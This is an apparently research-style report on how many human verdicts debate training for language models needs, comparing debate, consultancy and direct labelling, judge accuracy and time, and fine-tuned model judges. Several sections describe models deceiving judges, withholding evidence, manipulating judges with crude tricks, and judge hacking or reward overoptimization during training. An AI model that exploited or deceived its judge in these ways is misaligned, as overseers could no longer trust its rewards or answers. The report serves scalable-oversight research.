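# Judge-label efficiency of debate training for language models

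## What is a judge label, and where does debate training use one?

Debate training rewards a language model for winning arguments. Two copies of the model take opposite sides of a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Each decision is called a verdict, or judge label. The training procedure then adjusts the model to argue more like the winning side. The judge can be a person or another language model, usually a weaker one.

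Developers already train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. For a long technical report or a proof in an unfamiliar field, a sound rating may take an expert several hours, and a hurried rating may reward an answer that only looks right. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and debate is one proposed solution. If an opponent as able as the answer's author searches for flaws, the judge has less to find alone, and each human verdict might then supervise more work, or harder work. Testing whether it does requires counting the verdicts, which are used at several points in the process.

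### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) describes debate training as a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads everything and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so a debater benefits from exposing any weakness in the opposing case. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

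The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed the dispute to one point that is easy to check, so the judge does not have to weigh everything there is to know about the two places. This depends on both sides finding their best moves, which is the purpose of the training. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which ideal debaters let a judge with limited computing power settle problems far harder than it could solve alone, but they treated whether the claim holds for real judges as an empirical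 question.

Their own experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier trained to guess a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, which then chose the likelier of the two claimed digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was counted as winning an image if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest player won 85.2% of the images in debate. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

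So a judge that sees very little can decide well if opponents choose what it sees. But the experiment used no trained debaters. A search program picked the pixels by trying thousands of continuations against the judge, and the experimenters decided beforehand which player would lie. They used all the labels to train the judge, which learned from digits with known answers and then stayed fixed. Later work with language models has often kept that arrangement.

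### Judging without an opponent

In ordinary training from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and the reward model then scores outputs in people's place. A language model can also do the judging from the start. In the baseline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model judge reads a single solution to a mathematics problem and votes on whether its final answer is correct. Both methods are forms of direct labelling, in which the judge sees only the answer and whatever its author chose to say for it, with no second debater. If the judge cannot tell true from false, this training rewards the model for sounding truthful.

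*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy to represent the worst case of this. One expert, the consultant, argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge, with no opponent. The consultant is assigned the right or wrong answer at random. This makes consultancy comparable with a debate between two answers, since a judge who guesses is right half the time in both. It also makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because a model in ordinary training tries to choose the right answer and may succeed far more than half the time.

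*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged the weakness and added two comparisons. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which side to argue, and in direct question-answering, the judge answers without help from a stronger model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added others, including "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a case for each answer side by side but neither consultant has read the other's. Comparing double consultancy with debate shows how much rebuttal helps. Outperforming consultancy is weak evidence that debate also outperforms direct labelling, and only outperforming direct labelling would show that debate saves labels.

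### The reading test

Much of the evidence comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions by paid writers and annotators on stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Readers with unlimited time answered each question, as did five others who had 45 seconds. About half of the questions (3,360) form a hard subset that most of the hurried readers got wrong. People who read the whole text reach 93.5% accuracy overall and 89.1% on the hard subset.

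Debate researchers turn this into a hidden-information setting. They keep two of the four options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software marks which quotations are genuine. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, a judge saw on average 3.5% of the story. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018, when no model argued better than a person, that debaters who know more than the judge could stand in for debaters who think better.

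A practical advantage of this setting is that debaters concede less often, because a long story usually contains some quotation to support either side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that on many other question sets a model assigned the wrong answer tends to give up and admit it, so the judge scores well for a reason unrelated to debate. The disadvantage is that a judge who lacks the text differs from one who has it but cannot follow the reasoning, and future supervisors may well be in the second position.

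### One training step

Arnesen and colleagues used the reading test to train a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model debates a copy of itself (self-play) over two turns, with one side as the target for that round. Each time the target speaks, it writes two alternative speeches and the debate splits into two branches, so two turns produce four complete transcripts. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, reads the transcripts and gives four verdicts, one for each, in the form of a probability that the target's answer is right.

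The verdicts then become rewards. Suppose that the two transcripts containing the target's first opening speech earn 0.8 and 0.6, and the two containing its alternative earn 0.5 and 0.3. The openings score the averages, 0.7 and 0.4. Each closing speech appears in only one transcript and takes that transcript's score. The round therefore yields three pairs of speeches to compare, one pair of openings and two of closings. For each pair the procedure computes how strongly the model should prefer the better speech,

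P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂))),

where C₁ and C₂ are the two scores and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. The openings give 1 / (1 + e^(−2.1)), or about 0.89. Training then shifts the model's own probabilities for the two speeches towards that figure. At no point does the calculation use the correct answer to the question.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used a simpler form of this step, in which one copy of a model solved a mathematics problem and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker model, frozen throughout, acted as judge, reading both and voting eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The proposer chose what to defend, whereas in the reading test the experimenter assigned the sides.

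### Where the human labels go

A person could give any of these verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues collected data in two rounds, each covering 1,252 questions with two debates per question and four transcripts per debate, for a total of 10,016 verdicts per round. Human judges would have needed about 1,700 hours for both rounds, assuming five minutes per transcript. Irving and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and proposed that people judge a sample of debates while a model learns to predict their verdicts on the rest. They expected the predictor to need comparatively little data because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

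Human labels can therefore serve four purposes: building or calibrating a model judge, rewarding the debaters, auditing the results, and sometimes writing example debates for the model to imitate before it starts to compete. The 2024 experiment covers all four.

| Purpose | What Arnesen and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Building the model judge | 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts (851 debates, 760 consultancies) |
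| Rewarding the debaters | No human labels; about 20,000 verdicts from the model judge |
| Auditing the results | 433 questions with known answers |
| Example debates | 97 debates between people, plus 335 between copies of GPT-4 |

A model judge reduces the number of human labels needed during debate training to zero, however long training runs. But a judge fitted to human verdicts can inherit their faults, and Arnesen and colleagues estimated that roughly 10% of theirs might be wrong. Fitting the judge takes a fixed number of labels, and one judge can serve many training runs, so the number of labels per run depends on how often developers reuse the judge and on whether it stays reliable when the debaters change. An off-the-shelf judge, such as the one in the 2026 mathematics experiment, needs no new labels. Its developers may have used human feedback in its general training, but that training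 serves many uses besides debate, so it seems fair not to count that feedback.

Auditing looks cheap in the table only because Pang and colleagues had already paid for the benchmark. They spent $9.10 on each question, including the cost of those they discarded. Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so checking whether debate training had worked would require new labels from people who can find the truth by other means.

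### Labels and minutes

Label efficiency, in its simplest form, is the accuracy gained per human label:

label efficiency = (accuracy after training − accuracy before) / number of human labels.

A comparison that counts labels but ignores reading time can favour the method that takes more human time. Suppose that 1,000 direct labels raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and that debate training achieves the same with 400 human verdicts. Debate is then two and a half times as efficient per label. But if a direct label takes two minutes and a verdict on a debate takes ten, direct labelling takes 2,000 minutes and debate takes 4,000.

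The time a direct label takes is hard to determine. In the work of Pang and colleagues, annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer all 20 of its questions, or about three minutes a question. Someone with only one question to answer would still have to read the passage. A 45-second limit makes labeling faster, but the labels are then usually wrong on the hard subset. Debate therefore has to be compared with careful labeling, counting all the time that takes.

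Michael and colleagues built the trade-off into their rules. A judge could end the debate at any point, and scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. For a judge at 70%, one more round breaks even if it lifts that probability to about 72.5%. Accuracy under such a rule is accuracy within a limited budget of attention, which is closer to what a developer would be buying.

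### Two kinds of accuracy

The accuracy in the formula for label efficiency could be either judge accuracy or answer accuracy. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known right answer. Answer accuracy is the share of the trained model's own answers that are right, regardless of the judge's verdict. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that experiments had so far shown that the supervisor can become more accurate, but that the goal is to make the trained model more accurate.

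The two can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 problems, a judge accepts or rejects each answer, and training the model has two possible outcomes.

| | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judge accuracy | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70% | 50 |
| Outcome A | 75 | 52 | 10 | 62% | 67 |
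| Outcome B | 55 | 52 | 37 | 89% | 60 |

In outcome A, the model learns to solve more problems but also to make its remaining mistakes look convincing, so answer accuracy rises by 15 points while judge accuracy falls by 8. In outcome B, it solves fewer problems but explains its correct answers more clearly, so judge accuracy rises while answer accuracy falls. The reward goes up in both cases because the judge accepts more answers than before, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell the two outcomes apart. Judge hacking occurs when the reward rises because the model has found the judge's errors.

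A study's design determines which kinds of accuracy it can report. In the usual reading test, the experimenter assigns the sides and the same model defends the wrong answer half the time, so the debates measure the judge's accuracy but not the model's. The 2026 mathematics experiment measures both, because the proposer commits to an answer that software can check against the solution. Many studies also report a win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, and often convert it into an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters argue a question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Win rate requires no answer key, so studies can report it even when nobody knows the correct answer.

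## How accurate and how costly is a human verdict on a debate?

In experiments since 2022, human judges have given the right verdict in 54% to 88% of debates. Where researchers recorded the time, a verdict took between four and eleven minutes. Accuracy and time both depend on what the judge could look up, how well the debaters argued and what the judge believed beforehand.

### When the judge could open the text

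The first results, from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), were discouraging. People who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole story were no more accurate with the arguments than without them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested whether adding rebuttals would make the arguments useful to judges. The researchers paid professional writers to add a counter-argument to each side. They tried out 32 freelance judges and kept the better-performing half. For each judgment, a judge had five minutes with the question, two possible answers, excerpts chosen by the writers, and the story itself. The same judges worked with and without the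 arguments. Without the arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. After reading both arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the judges made fewer mistakes in both conditions, but the arguments still made no difference.

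A likely reason for the result is that judges working without the arguments already had most of what a debate can offer. They had the story and the excerpts that the debaters thought most telling, which the earlier experiment had shown to be useful on their own, so the arguments could add only reasoning. Weak writing doesn't explain the result, since the researchers themselves rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

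In the pilot, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over their first judgment, 56 seconds over a second one after the next round of material, and 117 seconds over a third with the story open, or about four minutes in all. The writers spent about an hour on a story with 10 to 14 questions and earned roughly $25 for it, or about $2 for each counter-argument. Model debaters remove most of the expense of writers.

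### Hiding the text

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

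GPT-4 was poor at both debating and deceiving the judge. About a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. GPT-4's weakness at deception makes consultancy look safer than it would be with a more capable model.

Human debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The difference in reading was smaller, because two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant did. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so judges read about 11% less in a debate. They also needed less quoted evidence from the story, about 980 characters instead of 1,610.

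The results look worse under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, which deducts points for every extra round. A judge who immediately answered "50%" would score −1. Judges of human debates did slightly better, averaging −0.89, but judges in the other three conditions did worse, averaging between −1.16 and −1.24. One cause was overconfidence, since in every condition judges who said they were at least 90% sure were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

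The researchers read the wrong verdicts, about two dozen from debates and two dozen from consultancies. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A quarter of the mistakes came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The main problem in consultancy, found in 52% of the mistakes, was that a dishonest consultant withheld the decisive passage and nobody else was there to produce it.

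By 2024 models could debate well enough to help human judges. For their human trial, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, picking the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. They hired 30 judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. In 953 test verdicts, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

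Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, even though judges could then steer the argument towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges' confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In the debates without questions, judges gave 65% of verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right.

Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 verdicts, including those from training and trial rounds. That is an average of at least nine minutes per verdict, though most people can read the transcripts, which are no more than 900 words, in about four. Judges therefore spend much of their time questioning, weighing and explaining, and shorter transcripts would save only part of the total. Discarding the least confident third of verdicts raises the judging time per remaining verdict from about nine minutes to fourteen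 and cuts the error rate from 12% to 6%.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had little reason to hold prior opinions about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, and 91% of them started within five points of 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

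Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views account for most of the gap. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference in their final accuracy between the two was not statistically significant.

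In the consultancy sessions, a lone adviser often talked judges out of a correct answer. In 140 sessions the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and only 49% of those judges kept their answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 39.5% did.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported the latest and largest set of human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supercomputers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The five experiments used 507 people, and in the single-judge experiments each person saw one debate or consultancy. About half began with a false belief about the general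 subject, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate moved 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who started out right to the wrong one. Consultancy persuaded people about equally well in either direction, with 16 of 39 switching to the right answer and 18 of 41 switching away from it. It also raised people's confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale without improving their accuracy.

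That is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that the resulting verdicts are good labels. Chance could plausibly produce 53 correct answers out of 92, as well as the nine-point lead over consultancy in groups of this size. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related point. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original point before reading the debate. The 58.4% is also not clearly better than chance.

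Combining judges produced the highest scores. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and counted their votes. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. But each group answer requires three human verdicts, and single judges in two of the three experiments that supplied the votes were already right about 61% of the time, so tripling the labels added about four points with weighted votes. Discussion produced no clear gain. People who talked the debate over in a chat room for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. Another 105 people were right 54.3% of the time after reading a debate and 57.1% after discussing it with two language models, a change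 well within the range of chance.

### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models, collecting more than 75,000 verdicts. Before reading a debate, the five commercial models already chose the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time, far more often than people did. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of them, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to about chance level, 47.5%, after reading the arguments.

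To make the models resemble uninformed people, the researchers instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the subject and half a true one. Starting accuracy fell to around 50%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did little for the other commercial models. This setup doesn't represent a mistaken person well, because the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to abandon that viewpoint if given strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its assigned view may just be following the first instruction.

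Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for a panel of seven judges drawn from a mixture of models, each with its own persona.

Carro and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a judge who already knows the facts has little to learn from hearing them argued. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found something similar with model judges on programming and logic tasks. Debate beat consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

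### Why the results differ

| Study | Evidence the judge could rely on | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | The story, for five minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
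| Carro and colleagues, single judge | The debaters' word | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

For the last two studies, the column headed "No arguments" gives the debate judges' own first answers.

Judges' accuracy after a debate follows the quality of the evidence fairly closely. In the reading test, where software checks the quotations, a debater can quote selectively but cannot invent a passage. Carro and colleagues had no such check in their debates and told judges not to look anything up. In one debate, the honest side points out that Concorde began flying passengers in 1976, and the other side denies that any aircraft had reached supersonic speeds reliably enough for commercial use. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can only go by how each side sounds. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

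Hidden text also inflates the apparent benefit of debate in some comparisons. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate beat unaided guessing by 28 points, but that gap includes everything the judges learned from the quotations alone. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is a better guide to what the opponent added. The lead is close to ten points in the other three studies too, but consultancy is an easy baseline, so the lead is little evidence of how debate would compare with direct labelling.

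Length seems to matter less. Parrish and colleagues found that adding a second turn made no difference, and Elasky and colleagues, using model judges, could remove the rebuttal rounds without measurable loss. However, Michael and colleagues traced mistakes to judges who stopped too early, which suggests that one exchange of replies is worth having when the judge is human. Questions from the judge don't explain the differences either, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy with and without them.

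Collecting more verdicts averages out most of the errors made by judges with no prior opinion, but not those made by judges with a false belief, who make the same error each time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce such systematic errors in oversight. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a false belief about the subject improved from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, a large improvement that still left most of them wrong. Training on such verdicts would reward the false side more often than the true one, however many verdicts a developer bought.

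Khan and colleagues also used more experienced judges, who had passed a selection process and practiced for weeks, while Carro and colleagues' judges were paid volunteers seeing their first debate. No experiment has varied training and evidence separately, so nobody can say how much of the 30-point difference between the studies comes from each.

All of these debates were free-form, so the judge weighed a whole transcript. Irving and colleagues' original proposal was stricter. Its debaters narrow their dispute until one small point settles it, which should make the verdict quicker and safer. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of the looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

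### Minutes per correct verdict

Rahman and colleagues report an average of about 11 minutes per session, which covers the judge's first answer, three rounds of argument and a written justification. Dividing that time by the judges' accuracy gives the average time per correct verdict.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Minutes per verdict | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per correct verdict | 15.7 | 18.3 |
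| Minutes per correct verdict beyond chance | 55 | 110 |
| Minutes per correct verdict beyond the judges' first answers | 159 | no gain |

By the simplest calculation, debate takes about 14% less time per correct verdict than consultancy. This difference is uncertain because the 11 minutes is an average over both methods. If debates took 11.9 minutes and consultancies 10.1, the time per correct verdict would be the same.

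Counting every correct verdict also overstates what both methods achieve, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Beyond chance, debate produced 20 correct verdicts per hundred and consultancy 10, so debate took half as much judging for each one. In the last row, judges were right 63.2% of the time before anyone argued, and 448 debates, about 82 hours of work, added roughly 31 correct verdicts, at more than two and a half hours each. A developer who could get the first answers in a minute apiece might do better to ask more people and skip the debates. That would require people's mistakes to be independent, which they probably aren't on a subject like COVID-19.

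The reading test would give a more favorable result, because unaided judges know so little on that test. At nine minutes a verdict, Khan and colleagues' figures imply about 32 minutes for each correct verdict beyond the 60% that people reach by guessing. This estimate is rough because the nine minutes is again an average that covers several methods and includes practice rounds.

Carro and colleagues paid debate judges an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48. The difference reflects how the judges were recruited as well as the work they did. Carro and colleagues don't report how long a session took, but if it had taken 11 minutes, a debate verdict would have cost about £3.10, which works out to about £5.40 per correct verdict.

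Arnesen and colleagues estimated that replacing their model judge with people would take 1,700 hours, assuming five minutes per transcript. At 11 minutes, it would take nearly 3,700 hours. Their two-turn debates were shorter than Rahman and colleagues' sessions and involved no questioning, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

### Verdicts that trained no debater

None of the human verdicts in these five experimental programmes served as a live reward for training a model, though some determined rewards for people. Parrish and colleagues paid writers 20 cents for each pilot judge they persuaded of a right answer and 75 cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one, and Michael and colleagues ranked their debaters on a leaderboard. The models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026, stayed fixed while people judged them. Khan and colleagues used another model to select arguments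 for persuasiveness. Some human verdicts later became training data for a model judge.

The accuracy figures describe judges whom no model had yet learned to exploit. Michael and colleagues' judges had habits that a debater could use, such as stopping after the first round or trusting an intuition that the dishonest side had reinforced. A student debater who meets a judge a few dozen times may never notice these habits, but a model trained with thousands of that judge's verdicts as its reward would have far more chances to learn to exploit them.

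## Can a limited set of human verdicts train a model judge to stand in for people?

Arnesen and colleagues used about 1,600 human verdicts to turn a general-purpose language model into a well-calibrated debate judge. The judge then gave some 20,000 verdicts during debate training, about twelve for each human one. If each human verdict took nine minutes, the average in Khan and colleagues' experiment, all of them would have taken around 240 hours. Each further verdict from the judge saves more human work, provided that the judge stays accurate on new debaters and that debaters don't learn to exploit it. Experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt both conditions.

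### Correcting an agreeable judge

GPT-4-Turbo, the starting point for the judge, sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. Even if it never rejected a correct answer, it could be right in at most 78% of cases. It was also overconfident. Its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, more extreme than its accuracy justified.

A judge's overconfidence matters because its probability serves as the reward. Suppose two alternative speeches deserve probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. With the formula that Arnesen and colleagues used, the training target would be a mild preference of about 67% for the better speech. If an overconfident judge gives 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the target becomes 99.8%, and the model learns to treat a slight advantage as decisive.

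To correct both faults, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on transcripts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues. They trained a single judge on both debates and consultancies. For each transcript, it had to reproduce the human judge's choice and stated confidence, between 50% and 100%, even where the human was wrong. For Khan and colleagues' consultancies, they showed the model only the first round of speeches but used the human verdict from after the third, because nobody had recorded an earlier one. They justified this mismatch by noting that extra rounds had not made judges more accurate.

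Even after fine-tuning, the percentages the model wrote out were less well calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name when announcing the winner. The researchers used those probabilities as the reward.

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds, and its calibration was close to ideal. In the team's preliminary experiments, which used single-turn debates and different debaters, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. It also lowered the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the truth, from 0.29 to 0.17. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judge did before fine-tuning. Two crude tricks, such as opening and closing a speech by restating the wrong answer as correct, raised the untrained judge's error rate by 10 percentage points but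 had no effect on the fine-tuned judge.

Most of the judge's accuracy therefore came from GPT-4-Turbo's general training. Training on human verdicts added about five points of accuracy. It also gave the judge calibrated probabilities and some resistance to manipulation, which arguably matter more than the added accuracy when the judge's verdicts are used as rewards.

### How many verdicts are enough?

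Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on one fixed set of transcripts, which gives only one point on a learning curve. Nobody seems to have published a debate experiment comparing judges trained on different numbers of verdicts, such as 200, 800 and 3,200. The closest substitute is older work on the reward models used in ordinary training from human feedback.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to avoid the cost of human labels. The gold model compared pairs of responses and marked the better one. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked whether the gold score also improved.

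With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that threshold, more data improved all of them, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, though some of OpenAI's other internal findings contradicted this. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score.

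Better proxies also withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by how far the language model's outputs had moved from where they started. If d is the square root of that distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the gold score under best-of-N sampling follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it began at d = α/β, even though the proxy's own score keeps climbing. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve on samples of up to 1,000 outputs and it correctly predicted results for 60,000. In these terms, extra labels and larger proxies buy a higher peak, but training past the peak still makes the model worse.

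Arnesen and colleagues used 1,611 transcripts, fewer than Gao and colleagues' threshold. About a tenth of the labels were wrong, whereas those from Gao's gold model were right by definition. The debate judge still improved, plausibly because GPT-4-Turbo could already follow an argument and needed only to correct its habits, while the reward models of 2022 had to learn what a good response was almost from scratch. If so, the threshold is a poor guide to how many verdicts a debate judge needs today.

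Over-optimization has appeared in more settings than the threshold has. Direct alignment methods train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov (2024) found that they deteriorate in much the same way as methods that use one, often before completing a single pass through the data. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a variant of one such direct alignment method.

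Developers of general-purpose judges have mostly solved the shortage of labels by taking them from stronger models. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or four cents each, and still names cost as the limit on collecting more. A human verdict on a debate costs dollars. But labels from GPT-4 teach a judge to agree with GPT-4, and a developer supervising the strongest available model has no stronger one to supply labels.

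### Newer debaters and older judges

A judge learns from transcripts of particular debaters, and later debaters may argue differently. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on transcripts of people and versions of GPT-4, then used it to assess a small Llama model whose speeches it had never seen. When the Llama consultant had learned from example speeches but had not yet trained to persuade the judge, the judge voted for it only 36% of the time, whereas a calibrated judge should have done so about half the time. The researchers suspected that the judge was reacting either to weaker arguments or to an unfamiliar style.

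Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ageing directly in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, though with solutions rather than debates. Each judge saw a competition-style mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers divided the models that wrote the solutions into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judge models on the older group's solutions, using three methods for each.

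All nine judges trained on the older solutions were less accurate on the newer group's solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer solutions instead raised accuracy on them for all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It did less harm to accuracy on the older solutions, where these judges scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the older ones. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on verdicts about the latest debaters.

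Judges may not need to be retrained from scratch for newer solutions. Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older solutions and trained them further on newer ones. For two of the three models, these judges did about as well on the newer solutions as judges trained on those alone. New problems reduced performance more than new authors did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on problems absent from their training than on new solutions to problems they had trained on, by as much as 10.2 points.

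These judges learned from answer keys, so human error did not contribute to the decline. A judge trained on debates might decline less, because an opponent as capable as the author can point out new kinds of mistake, or more, because both speakers' styles change at once. Nobody has run the same test with debate transcripts. If each generation of debaters did need another 1,600 verdicts, collecting them would take roughly 240 hours each time instead of only once.

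### How quickly a model finds its judge's errors

The newer models in that experiment were not trained to deceive anyone. When a model's reward depends on a particular judge, training shifts its outputs toward whatever that judge scores highly. The judge therefore faces unfamiliar outputs much sooner, and they are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

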